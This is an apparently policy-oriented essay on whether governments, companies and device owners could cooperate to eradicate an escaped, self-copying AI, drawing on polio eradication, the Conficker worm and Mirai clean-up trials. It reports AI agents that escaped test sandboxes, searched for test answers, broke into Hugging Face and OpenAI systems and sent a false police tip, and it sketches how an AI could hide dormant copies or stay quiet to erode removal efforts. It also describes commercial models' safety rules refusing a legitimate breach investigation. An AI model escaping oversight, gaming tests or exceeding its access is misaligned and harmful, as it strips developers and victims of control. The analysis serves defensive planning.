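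Smaller models weaken this reply. In Zhou and Freeman's tests, a model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) worked out how to get an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. They also split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes. It produced 0.39 tokens (fragments of words) per second, or about 1,000 English words an hour. An AI that slow could do little damage quickly, but Zhou and Freeman think it might still double its number of copies within days, and nobody could shut it off from one central point.

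A stored copy also may not need a person to start it. Gruetzemacher describes an AI that leaves dormant copies on consumer devices, along with a simple program that revives them when restrictions ease. This would take long planning and considerable hacking skill, and nobody has shown an AI doing it. Still, the possibility means that authorities could not assume a dormant copy was harmless.

In a hypothetical example, an escaped AI has a million running copies. Every three days the number doubles, and defenders then delete 90% of the copies. The total falls by four-fifths each round, and the last copy is gone after 27 days. If defenders delete only 60% each round, removal takes about six months, and if they delete less than 50%, the number of copies keeps growing. If they stop with 100 copies left, the number returns to a million in about 40 days.

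Defenders also have to reach the 90% in every country, as in Barrett's model of vaccination. If they delete every copy in most countries but none in a country that holds a tenth of them, the AI survives there and can spread again. Deleting a copy is more like curing a patient than vaccinating one, because the AI can return to a device until someone fixes the weakness that let it in.

The first premise is too strong, because many surviving copies would never run again. But it is close to true for an AI that can run on ordinary devices and restart itself.

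### Whether every holder must cooperate

Eradication could succeed even if someone kept the weights in secure storage, as laboratories keep smallpox. The campaign would only need those who let the AI run freely to stop, or to be cut off from everyone else. Many of them might not know they had it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how AI agents that an organisation believes it has shut down could persist as a "shadow population". Such an organisation might be glad to help once told.

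A government that wanted to keep the AI would be a more serious obstacle. Nobody profits from having polio, but a capable AI could be useful to an army, an intelligence service or a criminal group. In the ten-country example, the last country needed compensation only for the cost of elimination. A government that valued the AI would also want compensation for giving it up, and might not believe that rival governments had deleted their copies.

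No institution could overrule such a government. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* concludes that once copies are spreading across many organisations' systems, no party has the authority to enforce a shutdown everywhere. WHO lacks that kind of authority too, but every government knows to contact it about polio.

### What the United States could do alone

A powerful government might try to act without other countries' consent. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), another RAND paper, examines three drastic measures that the United States might be able to take quickly and alone against an AI that threatened humanity.

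The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. One explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take around 150. Nobody knows how much equipment would fail, since a windowless building with metal siding cuts the pulse to a tenth of its strength. The explosions could wreck the power grids that people need to survive and to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers would probably think a nuclear war had started.

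Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but hard to do. Governments could disable the root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run these servers, nine of them based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But most lookups would keep working for about a day from stored records, and a capable AI might manage without the system. Governments could also stop the companies that carry traffic between networks, but most of these companies are probably outside the United States. Physically disconnecting the internet would mean cutting cables at more than a thousand exchange points around the world.

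Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it, and organise the work without the internet.

The last option is to build other AI systems to fight the escaped one, either by competing with it for computing power or by hunting down and deleting its copies. Vermeer considers these approaches relatively more likely to work, though highly speculative. A hunter could openly use entire data centres, while the escaped AI would have to take whatever computing power it could find. But a hunter with enough freedom to win might become a second escaped AI that people couldn't control.

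Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, and anything that requires lengthy coordination with other countries. The paper is therefore good evidence that the United States could not replace cooperation with force, but it does not show that a cooperative campaign would fail. Vermeer expects governments to have better options if they plan such a campaign before a crisis.

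### How quickly support would fade

The polio campaign has had to keep donors interested for 38 years. An AI that authorities caught in its first data centre might be removed within days, so long-term donor support would hardly matter. Gruetzemacher calls this early period the "self-exfiltration window", when a capable AI has begun operating independently but still depends on hardware that investigators can identify. Success during this window would depend on whether officials were willing to act within hours on incomplete evidence.

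If the AI had spread more widely, support could fade much faster than it has for polio, because the campaign would be more disruptive. The world economy produces roughly $300 billion of goods and services a day. A partial network shutdown that reduced this by 1% would cost about $3 billion a day, nearly three times GPEI's budget for all of 2025. Businesses and voters would bear most of that cost directly, and they would want the restrictions lifted as soon as the danger seemed to have passed.

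Gruetzemacher expects a contained AI to keep quiet, which would make restoring services very tempting. The surest way to remove it would be to replace the affected computers and network equipment before reconnecting anything. Gruetzemacher doubts governments would do this unless the AI had already come close to destroying civilisation.

Cybersecurity gives some reason for optimism. Companies already pay every year to keep intruders out of their systems, because they suffer when they don't. A low-level campaign of patching and deletion could draw on this spending long after politicians had lost interest. But it would achieve control rather than eradication, because each company would stop once its own systems were safe.

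### Whether the AI could weaken the campaign

An escaped AI might try to deceive or persuade the people removing it, and AI systems have already been more persuasive than skilled humans in experiments. But arguing for its own survival would reveal that it had survived, so it might do better to stay silent while the burden of the shutdown reduces support for removing it, or to encourage people who already opposed the restrictions for their own reasons.

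The AI's need for hardware also limits it. A model spread across TV boxes and writing 1,000 words an hour could do little political campaigning. A large model in a data centre could do more, but authorities would have a better chance of finding it and switching it off. The pessimistic argument applies most strongly to an AI that is both hard to find and good at influencing people. At present, an AI with more of one quality tends to have less of the other, though that may soon change if small models keep improving.

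### A simulated crisis

RAND has tested how American officials and experts might respond to an escaped AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. Each run lasted about two hours and had 11 to 14 participants, who played senior members of the US National Security Council and advised the president. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

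The exercise began with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Participants did not know who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide, taking over factories for unknown reasons.

Participants disagreed most about how to respond while they still didn't know who was responsible. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move against Taiwan. If an AI had launched it, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. They thought the United States could hardly do both. In a real crisis, the AI could be easiest to remove during the days spent deciding.

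Two groups also discussed what civilians should do, and neither reached a consensus. Some participants wanted civilians to help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the response.

The groups agreed more about what the government lacked. All four doubted that it could shut down selected systems on a large scale, and wanted arrangements with the companies that make and run them. Participants noted that expertise in AI is concentrated in private firms and that the government would depend on network owners to learn what the AI was doing. All four groups also wanted a back channel to China set up before any crisis.

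The exercises help show which decisions would be difficult, but they reveal little about whether political will would last. Participants had no voters to answer to and no bills to pay, and the scenario ended about a week after the attack, when fear would still be high. Everyone played an American official, so nobody had to decide whether the Chinese government should believe the American one. A better test of the last stage of removal would start three months later, with no attacks for weeks, much of the network still down and an election approaching.

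### Political will in late 2026

Fox and colleagues' first sign of political commitment is what a government says, and the American position has wavered. In September 2026 President Donald Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). By early November he did not "mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

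A president who changes position this quickly could also come to support emergency action, especially after a visible disaster. But removing an escaped AI would require the president to stick to an unpopular decision after news coverage of the disaster had ended.

The US government has begun to build institutions. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. (The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI.) In October he announced an AI task force under the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

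These steps might make an escape less likely and help companies notice one sooner. They provide no money for removing an AI that has already spread, and they don't oblige anyone outside the six companies to help. Companies can also abandon these voluntary commitments without breaking the law, which makes them weaker evidence of political will than a statute with penalties would be.

The United States has also announced a dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), which is close to what RAND's participants had asked for the year before. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI again in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). A government could use the channel to deny launching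 an attack, but the other government might not believe it. Joint drills, or an exchange of technical evidence about a minor incident, would be more convincing evidence that the channel would work.

### Who would pay

GPEI has a budget, donors and staff in the countries affected by polio. Nothing like it appears to exist for escaped AI, and work on removing one consists mostly of papers and exercises. RAND paid for Vermeer's paper and the Robot Insurgency exercises from its own income and gifts, including philanthropic ones, so no government commissioned either.

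The developer that lost control of the AI is the obvious party to charge, and the threat of a large bill would give developers a reason to be careful. But the damage could exceed what any company can pay, and investigators might never find out whose model it was. If someone had altered an open-weight model, its developer would deny responsibility.

Governments would probably have to pay for most of the work. A rich country that depends heavily on computers might gain enough from eradication to finance it everywhere, including replacing insecure devices in countries that could not afford to. Replacing 100 million devices at $50 each, for example, would cost $5 billion. That is less than GPEI's budget for 2022–2029, and less than the output lost in two days in the earlier example of a 1% loss. But the smallpox campaign's early shortage of money shows that governments may not fund eradication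 even when it is a bargain.

Money spent before an escape might do more good. Gruetzemacher argues for investing in resilience, which means making it harder for an AI to gain control of vital systems and making shutdowns less harmful. Examples include fitting power plants with physical off switches that no software can override, and stockpiling food and medicine. Leaders would be more willing to order a shutdown if they knew people would still have food.

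Gruetzemacher calls such measures politically tractable because, unlike a pause in AI development, they don't require anyone to give up a valuable technology. That may be too optimistic, since by Gruetzemacher's own account no country has acted on the ways researchers have found to feed people after a global catastrophe, and it is unclear which organisation could manage the security work. Spending on resilience also competes with needs that voters can already see. The best political argument for it may be that stronger power grids and food supplies would also help in wars, storms and ordinary cyberattacks, so a government could justify the spending even if no AI ever escaped.

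## Whether AI firms and hosting providers would cooperate

Governments own few of the computers an escaped AI could run on, so they would need companies to find it and switch it off. Three kinds of company matter most. The developer knows the model and can stop copies on its own machines. A company whose systems the AI breaks into can shut it out and report what happened. A hosting provider can cut off an account the AI is using.

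| Company | What it gains by acting and disclosing | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | less damage to pay for; a reputation for honesty | research time; public trust; a better defence in court |
| Victim | control of its own systems; help from police and other firms | customers' confidence |
| Hosting provider | fewer complaints and unpaid bills | the customer's fees; goodwill, if it cuts off someone innocent |

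The victim of an escaped AI has the strongest reason to act, but only on its own systems. An AI that pays its bills and attacks other people does its hosting provider little harm, so the provider has the least reason to act.

A host also has less incentive to cooperate as a campaign succeeds. Suppose a host with a million customers has a test that catches every account the AI uses but wrongly flags one innocent account in a thousand. If the AI has 10,000 accounts, the test flags those and about 990 innocent ones, so 91% of the accounts the host cuts off are the AI's. When the AI has only ten accounts left, the test still flags about 1,000 innocent customers, so the host would have to cut off about 100 of them for every AI account it removed.

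### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the company's systems. OpenAI had given the agents a difficult test of hacking skill, with some safeguards turned off and no internet access. The agents found a way onto the internet and searched for the test's answers.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* reconstructs about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July. The actions span four and a half days, and the agents spent about two and a half of those inside Hugging Face's systems, according to the extracts in Tildes' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Forlini (2026) writes in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the actions failed.

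This was not a full escape. Neither company has reported that the models' weights left OpenAI, so OpenAI could end the attack by stopping its own tests. The case therefore shows how companies behave when cooperation is fairly easy.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with an AI system that sorts through its security alerts. It removed the agents' access, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen passwords and reported the attack to law enforcement. It told the public in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, three days after the agents' last recorded action. It did not yet know whose AI was responsible.

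OpenAI had more warning but took longer to understand it. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report published with it in August.

| Date | What OpenAI saw or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; staff trace it to the hacking test, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
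| 4–7 July | The agents' activity causes an outage; OpenAI finds that they had taken over an internal server, repairs it and resumes testing |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own network starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face attack and informs the company |
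| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face with stopping the activity on its own systems, but also wrote that OpenAI's security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". In OpenAI's August timeline, however, the alert came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended and concerned a different target. Reuters had reported in July that OpenAI noticed the problem only well after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it. According to Seetharaman, Satter and Cai (2026), OpenAI replied that the reporting contained inaccuracies but did not say which. OpenAI's own dates agree with Reuters at least on the order of events.

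Hugging Face's response ended the attack only on its own systems. From 13 to 19 July the agents worked their way into OpenAI's internal network, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In disease-control terms, Hugging Face had achieved elimination, but only OpenAI, as the developer, could achieve eradication.

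OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July and reported by the 23rd that it had shut down all work involving that family of models. On 29 July it found one more version still running. Even with full authority over these computers and its own records of what ran on them, OpenAI still needed ten days to find the last copy. In a real escape, the search would extend to computers belonging to strangers. OpenAI kept the model's weights, but in encrypted storage.

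### What made the two firms work together

OpenAI and Hugging Face solved the case together. OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored elsewhere and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the passwords during its own response and had seen the name of an OpenAI server while investigating. If Hugging Face had kept quiet about the attack, OpenAI might have treated the passwords as an unrelated leak.

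Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help. Both companies had reasons to stay on good terms. OpenAI is a Hugging Face customer, and after the attack it gave Hugging Face special access to its models for security work. By 20 July, OpenAI also had little to gain from silence, because Hugging Face had gone public, the police were involved and OpenAI's server name was in Hugging Face's records. OpenAI's disclosure the next day was quick, but it is weak evidence of what the company would do if nobody else knew.

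Other AI companies unintentionally hindered the investigation. When Hugging Face tried to use commercial AI models to analyse the attack, the models' safety rules blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that had completed the copying cycle in Zhou and Freeman's experiments, and advises others to have such a model ready before an attack. To prepare for an escaped AI, developers could approve trusted investigators in advance so that refusals don't delay their work while the AI spreads.

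### What the outside services did

The agents used several other companies' services in the attack, including those of Modal, a New York firm that rents out computing power. A Modal customer had left a program open to the internet, so anyone could run code through it, and the agents used it as a base. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Fortune (2026) that Modal's platform "was not compromised in any way". His account seems right, since it matches OpenAI's report.

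Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI had named Modal in what they published on 28 July, and Bubna's statement came out when Reuters reported the company's involvement the same day. He said the gap was the customer's, which is true but also serves Modal's interests. A host that treats activity inside a customer's account as the customer's business will not look for an AI there.

OpenAI also found that the agents had got into four accounts on four services, using passwords that were already public. The agents used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two. They also sent traffic through free websites for sharing text and taking screenshots. OpenAI notified the services' owners afterwards. Neither company says that any of these services noticed the agents or cut them off.

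That is understandable, because each service saw only a small amount of ordinary-looking use. Hosts could help quickly if someone told them which account to close, just as a village can help vaccinators who know which child they missed. But hosts would be much less useful for finding the AI.

### Pauses and shutdown rules

Some developers have delayed their own work to deal with safety problems. After the July incident, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models and moved staff to security and safety work, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes another pause, from 20 September to 1 October, in the training and evaluation of the company's most capable models. OpenAI made this second pause because a research model had gained limited internet access, although nobody outside the company had been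 hurt.

Such pauses disrupt a company's work, and will become more disruptive. In September Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's AI agents produce more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers work. A shutdown that included those agents would halt most of the company's research. The pauses so far have been narrower, and they did not stop the company from selling new models. Around the start of September OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated as a "critical" cybersecurity risk.

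On 27 June, OpenAI staff saw an alert and let the test continue. Under the company's new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, and the company wants shutdown for severe problems to become fully automatic. Anthropic has moved toward automatic shutdown in its own tests, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that blocks an apparent escape attempt before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

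These rules are a better sign of commitment than a promise made after an accident, because the developer accepts in advance that it will lose research time to alarms that may be false. But a company can relax its own rules when a rival gets ahead. Each developer would find it easier to pause if it knew the others would too, which is the same assurance problem that governments face over eradication. The rules also apply only to the developer's own machines.

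### The Medicare and Philadelphia delays

Other victims waited much longer than Hugging Face to find out they had been breached. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026).

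In July Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam. Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

A company may report an incident late because it failed to notice it or because it noticed and said nothing. Better monitoring is the remedy for the first problem, and a legal duty to report, with penalties, is the remedy for the second. The Philadelphia case was at least partly a failure to notice. Anthropic deserves some credit for reporting it, since the police were unlikely to trace a spam message to an AI company. Anthropic then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

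In all three cases, the developer failed to notice promptly what its own AI was doing. The delay was short only where the victim detected the intrusion itself. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that an escaped AI could operate for months before anyone raised an alarm if it avoided well-defended targets.

One disclosure can lead to others. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found four models that had reached the open internet because its testing partner had connected them by mistake. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The search probably would have happened later, or not at all, if Hugging Face had kept its breach private.

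Victims also delay reporting breaches. An audit covered 165 data breaches that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare payments, reported to the privacy regulator between 2018–19 and 2024–25. The agency reported 71% of them at least 50 days after learning of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. So a government that is angry with an AI company for telling it late may itself be slow to tell others.

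### How domain registries fought Conficker

The best precedent for cooperation among companies that run the internet is the campaign against Conficker, a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another) that infected millions of Windows computers from November 2008. Each infected computer used the date to generate a list of 250 website names a day and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's author only had to register one of those names and put instructions there.

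Researchers worked out how the worm generated its lists of domain names, so they could register the names before the author did. In February 2009 Microsoft, security companies, academics and ICANN, which coordinates internet names, formed what became the Conficker Working Group, which had no legal authority over anyone.

In March the author released a version that would generate 50,000 domain names a day from 1 April, spread over about 110 endings such as .com and country codes. A different registry controls each ending. In less than a month, the group and ICANN had to persuade registries in more than 100 countries to block or reserve thousands of names, including some that already belonged to innocent owners.

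Blocking the names could fail if even one registry refused to help. Each infected computer tried 500 of the 50,000 names a day, so the author could have reached about 1% of the computers each day by registering a single name. If the names were spread evenly, one uncooperative registry would have left about 455 of them open. The author could have registered all of those and reached 99% of the infected computers within a day.

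The registries cooperated well enough to deny the author this route. Cooperation required little of them, each had a list of exactly what to block, and none had customers who wanted the worm to succeed. The author partly got around the block because the new version also let infected computers pass updates directly to one another. In April 2009 the author used this to install a spam program and fake antivirus software on some of them.

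The group's own *Lessons Learned* report says its greatest success was keeping the worm's author from controlling the infected computers, and its greatest failure was not being able to clean them. A registry can block a domain name but has no access to the computers that look it up. Most owners did not clean their machines. Internet providers could tell which customers were infected but had little reason to pay for help with a worm that had gone quiet. Six years later, nearly a million computers were still infected.

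The group therefore achieved control, which was almost enough for Conficker because the worm did little without orders. An escaped AI could choose its next step itself, so blocking website names might slow it or separate its copies but wouldn't leave them idle.

### Hosts that sell protection

Some hosting companies, known in the security industry as bulletproof hosts, advertise that they ignore complaints and police requests. They charge more than ordinary hosts for this refusal to cooperate, and their customers include ransomware gangs, who lock up victims' files and demand payment.

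Governments turned to sanctions against some hosting providers in 2025. In February, the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian host that had supplied the LockBit ransomware gang, and Dutch police seized 127 of its servers. The European Union sanctioned Stark Industries in May, and the United States sanctioned Aeza Group in July. In November, the United States, Britain and Australia jointly sanctioned another Russian company, Media Land.

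Sanctions make it a crime for banks, suppliers and network companies in those countries to do business with the host. They can't close a data centre in Russia, and the hosts adapted quickly. In November the US Treasury sanctioned a British company, Hypercore, saying that Aeza had moved its internet addresses there after being sanctioned in July. Stark had begun moving its business to new companies before the European sanctions took effect, according to the security firm Recorded Future. An AI that can double its number of copies in days could do so many times in the four months between the sanctions on Aeza and those on Hypercore.

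The companies that connect a host to the rest of the internet can act much faster. In November 2008 two of them cut off McColo, a Californian host popular with spammers, and the world's spam fell by more than half almost overnight. It returned to its old level within about four months, as the spammers found other hosts. A sudden drop in an AI's copies could help defenders a lot if they used the time to fix the machines it had been infecting. Otherwise the copies would return, as the spam did.

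Bulletproof hosts are probably a bigger danger with small models than with large ones, because they mostly rent out ordinary servers rather than the specialised chips that the most capable models need. A host that protects criminals may also stop protecting a customer that attacks its other customers, but no government should count on that.

### What the law makes developers report

Mogull (2026), in *Downwind of the Labs*, compares the July incident to a chemical leak. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI over its tests and had never agreed to the risk, so it was like a town downwind of a factory. Governments regulate factories because the people nearby can't protect themselves by choosing a different supplier. Mogull expects governments to regulate AI too if companies can't show they have control.

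California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an authority within 24 hours. Large developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company that can afford to train such models.

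Under the definition, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue either way about the July agents. A false police tip almost certainly would not qualify. Reports go to the state, and the law does not require developers to tell the victim.

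The 15-day limit is more than three times as long as the attack on Hugging Face lasted. It could prevent a months-long silence like the one in Australia, but it would not help anyone respond in time. The period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that monitors less will have fewer incidents to report. OpenAI's staff saw unauthorised internet access in late May but did not grasp its importance, and it is unclear whether that would count as discovery.

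SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, which leaves them room to interpret their own rules. In February a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its framework required for models with high cyber risk. OpenAI answered that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that this one couldn't. But the company has said it has no definitive way to measure that ability (Fortune, 2026).

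The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines. Developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights, and two days to report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused. The Act gave the European Commission power to fine developers of these models only from 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the Hugging Face attack.

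The EU duty applies to models that a company puts on the European market. The model that did most of the damage in July was an internal prototype OpenAI never meant to release, so it may fall outside the Act. This gap is serious because internal models are often more capable than public ones and run with fewer safeguards, as this one did.

### Whether hosts must know their customers

Banks have to check who their customers are, and American officials have tried to apply the same idea to cloud computing. An executive order in January 2021 told the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. The department's proposal, published three years later, would also have required them to report foreign customers who trained large AI models. The department had not finalized the rules when the administration changed in January 2025.

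Identity checks would make it harder for an AI to rent computers itself, and models could not reliably pass them at the start of 2026. But checking who opened an account doesn't show who is using it now, so the checks would have made no difference in July, when the agents used real people's leaked passwords and a program that a genuine Modal customer had left open.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives hosts a reason to remove illegal content once they know about it, because they can lose their protection from liability if they don't act promptly. But the Act also bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what customers store. That rule protects privacy, and it means that a host may lawfully wait for someone else to find an escaped AI.

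### How far law can replace goodwill

A court can compel a company to act if the company is in its jurisdiction and someone can specify exactly what it must do. In February 2010 Microsoft obtained a US court order against Waledac, a spam program that Conficker had installed the year before. The order forced VeriSign, the registry for .com, to cut off 277 domain names. Conficker itself used names under more than a hundred registries, and the defenders had needed those registries to cooperate voluntarily.

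A similar order could make an American cloud company close an account or a developer stop a model. It would work best if legislators created the power in advance and named the official who could use it. They could also promise to compensate customers whom a host cuts off by mistake. For the 100 innocent accounts in the earlier example, this would be a more direct remedy than appealing to the host's public spirit. Voluntary arrangements such as the White House Accord neither create such a power nor promise compensation.

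Law does less to make companies look for trouble. A regulator can require monitoring, but it has to rely on the company's engineers to recognise what they see, and in May and June OpenAI's engineers did not. A statute also cannot produce the kind of help that Hugging Face and OpenAI gave each other on 20 July, when they compared evidence before either was sure the two cases were connected. Heavy penalties might even discourage such help, since each firm's lawyers would want to know who was at fault before sharing anything. Aviation regulators deal with this problem by protecting people who promptly report their own mistakes, and AI regulators could do the same.

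American and European laws do not bind a host in a country that refuses to enforce them. Governments can isolate such a host by ordering network companies under their jurisdiction to stop carrying its traffic. However, this also cuts off the host's honest customers, and the host can reconnect through another network. If the host's own government protects it, outsiders need that government's permission to act, as polio vaccinators do in southern Afghanistan.

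## Whether users would cooperate

An escaped AI could run on devices in people's homes, where neither its developer nor a hosting provider can delete it. A campaign would then need the owners' help, perhaps to report odd behaviour, install an update, unplug a device or delete model files they had downloaded. The campaign might also ask people whose devices were clean to go without a service for days while engineers worked on it.

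Owners could fail to help for different reasons. Many would not notice the AI running on their TV box. Others would ignore a warning because the box still worked. Some would gain from keeping the AI, and a few might think it wrong to delete it. A reminder may be enough for someone who forgot, but it won't persuade someone who thinks deleting the AI is killing it.

### People who ignore the problem

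*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found that owners were slow to clean computers infected with the Conficker worm. Infected computers kept trying to contact domain names that the Conficker Working Group and others had taken over. The study used logs of these attempts from February 2009 to September 2014 to estimate infections in 62 countries.

In the median country, Conficker infections fell by 37% a year. At that rate, a million infected computers would take about 30 years to fall to one. In many countries, infections declined more slowly than use of the old Windows versions that Conficker could infect, so owners of infected machines were apparently slower than other people to buy a new computer.

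Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, ran national campaigns that told internet providers which customers had infected machines and offered those customers help. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that infections fell faster in these countries (p = 0.54, so chance could easily explain the difference). With so few countries running campaigns, the comparison could miss a modest benefit, and the providers may not have acted on what they were told. But two North American providers that did contact customers reported that some ignored repeated notices and others soon had machines reinfected with the worm.

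About 15% of the internet addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous program, also appeared in the Conficker logs. People who ignored one quiet infection had left their machines open to others, and an escaped AI could return to such machines after a clean-up.

### Cutting off the connection

Besides sending notices, internet providers can restrict the connections of customers with infected devices. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) describes a randomised trial at a European provider with several million customers. The trial covered customers whose devices had Mirai, a program that infects cameras, routers and other household devices. The provider quarantined one group, who could reach only 41 approved websites, such as those of banks and antivirus companies, and saw a page explaining how to clean their devices. It emailed the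 same advice to a second group and told a third group nothing for 14 days.

| What the provider did | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Nothing | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

Quarantine raised the clean-up rate by 18 percentage points over doing nothing, and email made no detectable difference. Mirai disappears when someone turns the device off and on again, which probably explains part of the high rate among customers who heard nothing. An AI that restarted itself after a power cut would survive this, and far fewer homes would get rid of it by accident.

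Many customers mistakenly ran antivirus software on a computer when a different device was infected. Even so, only five of 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined before the trial showed signs of reinfection in the following five months. Çetin and colleagues could not explain why so few were reinfected, given that vulnerable devices in their laboratory caught Mirai again within minutes.

Speed could matter more than the final clean-up rate. In the earlier example of an AI whose copies double every three days, the number would grow about 3.2-fold in five days without removals. In the trial, 88% of quarantined customers were clean after five days, compared with 60% of those who heard nothing. Removing 88% of the AI's copies after five days of growth would leave 38% of the original number, while removing 60% would leave 27% more than at the start. On these figures, quarantine could cause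 an AI to die out when it would otherwise keep spreading.

That calculation assumes that providers can detect every infected device. In the trial, the provider relied on a daily list that included only about a tenth of the infected addresses the researchers could detect by other means, so its 92% success rate applied only to customers it knew were infected.

Customers could also leave quarantine by filling in a form saying what they had done to fix the problem, and the provider had no direct way to check. A false claim on the form would resemble the false finger marks in polio campaigns. The provider withdrew this option from anyone it had to quarantine repeatedly within 30 days. The form also quickly freed customers who had been quarantined by mistake.

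*Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware* notes that quarantine works but is costly. The provider in the trial did not use it for its business customers or its cheaper brand. Çetin and colleagues doubt that providers will adopt it widely, because providers have little incentive to. A government that wanted quarantine ready for an escaped AI would probably have to pay for it or require it.

### People with something to lose

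Experience with unlicensed software hints at how people might behave if they could lose something by cleaning up. Asghari and colleagues compared each country's peak rate of Conficker infection with its rate of software piracy. After allowing for differences in digital development, countries with high piracy (one standard deviation above the average) had about 5.5 times as many infections per vulnerable user at the peak as countries with low piracy (one standard deviation below). One likely reason is that people with unlicensed copies of Windows turned off automatic updates for fear of losing the software, although Microsoft said it would send them security updates anyway.

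Someone who used an escaped AI for free work, or who had downloaded a model illegally, would have a similar reason to avoid an official clean-up tool. A campaign could promise not to prosecute people who deleted their copies, or give them a safe model in exchange. Such offers might persuade a student, but probably not a gang that earned its living from the AI.

### The protests over GPT-4o

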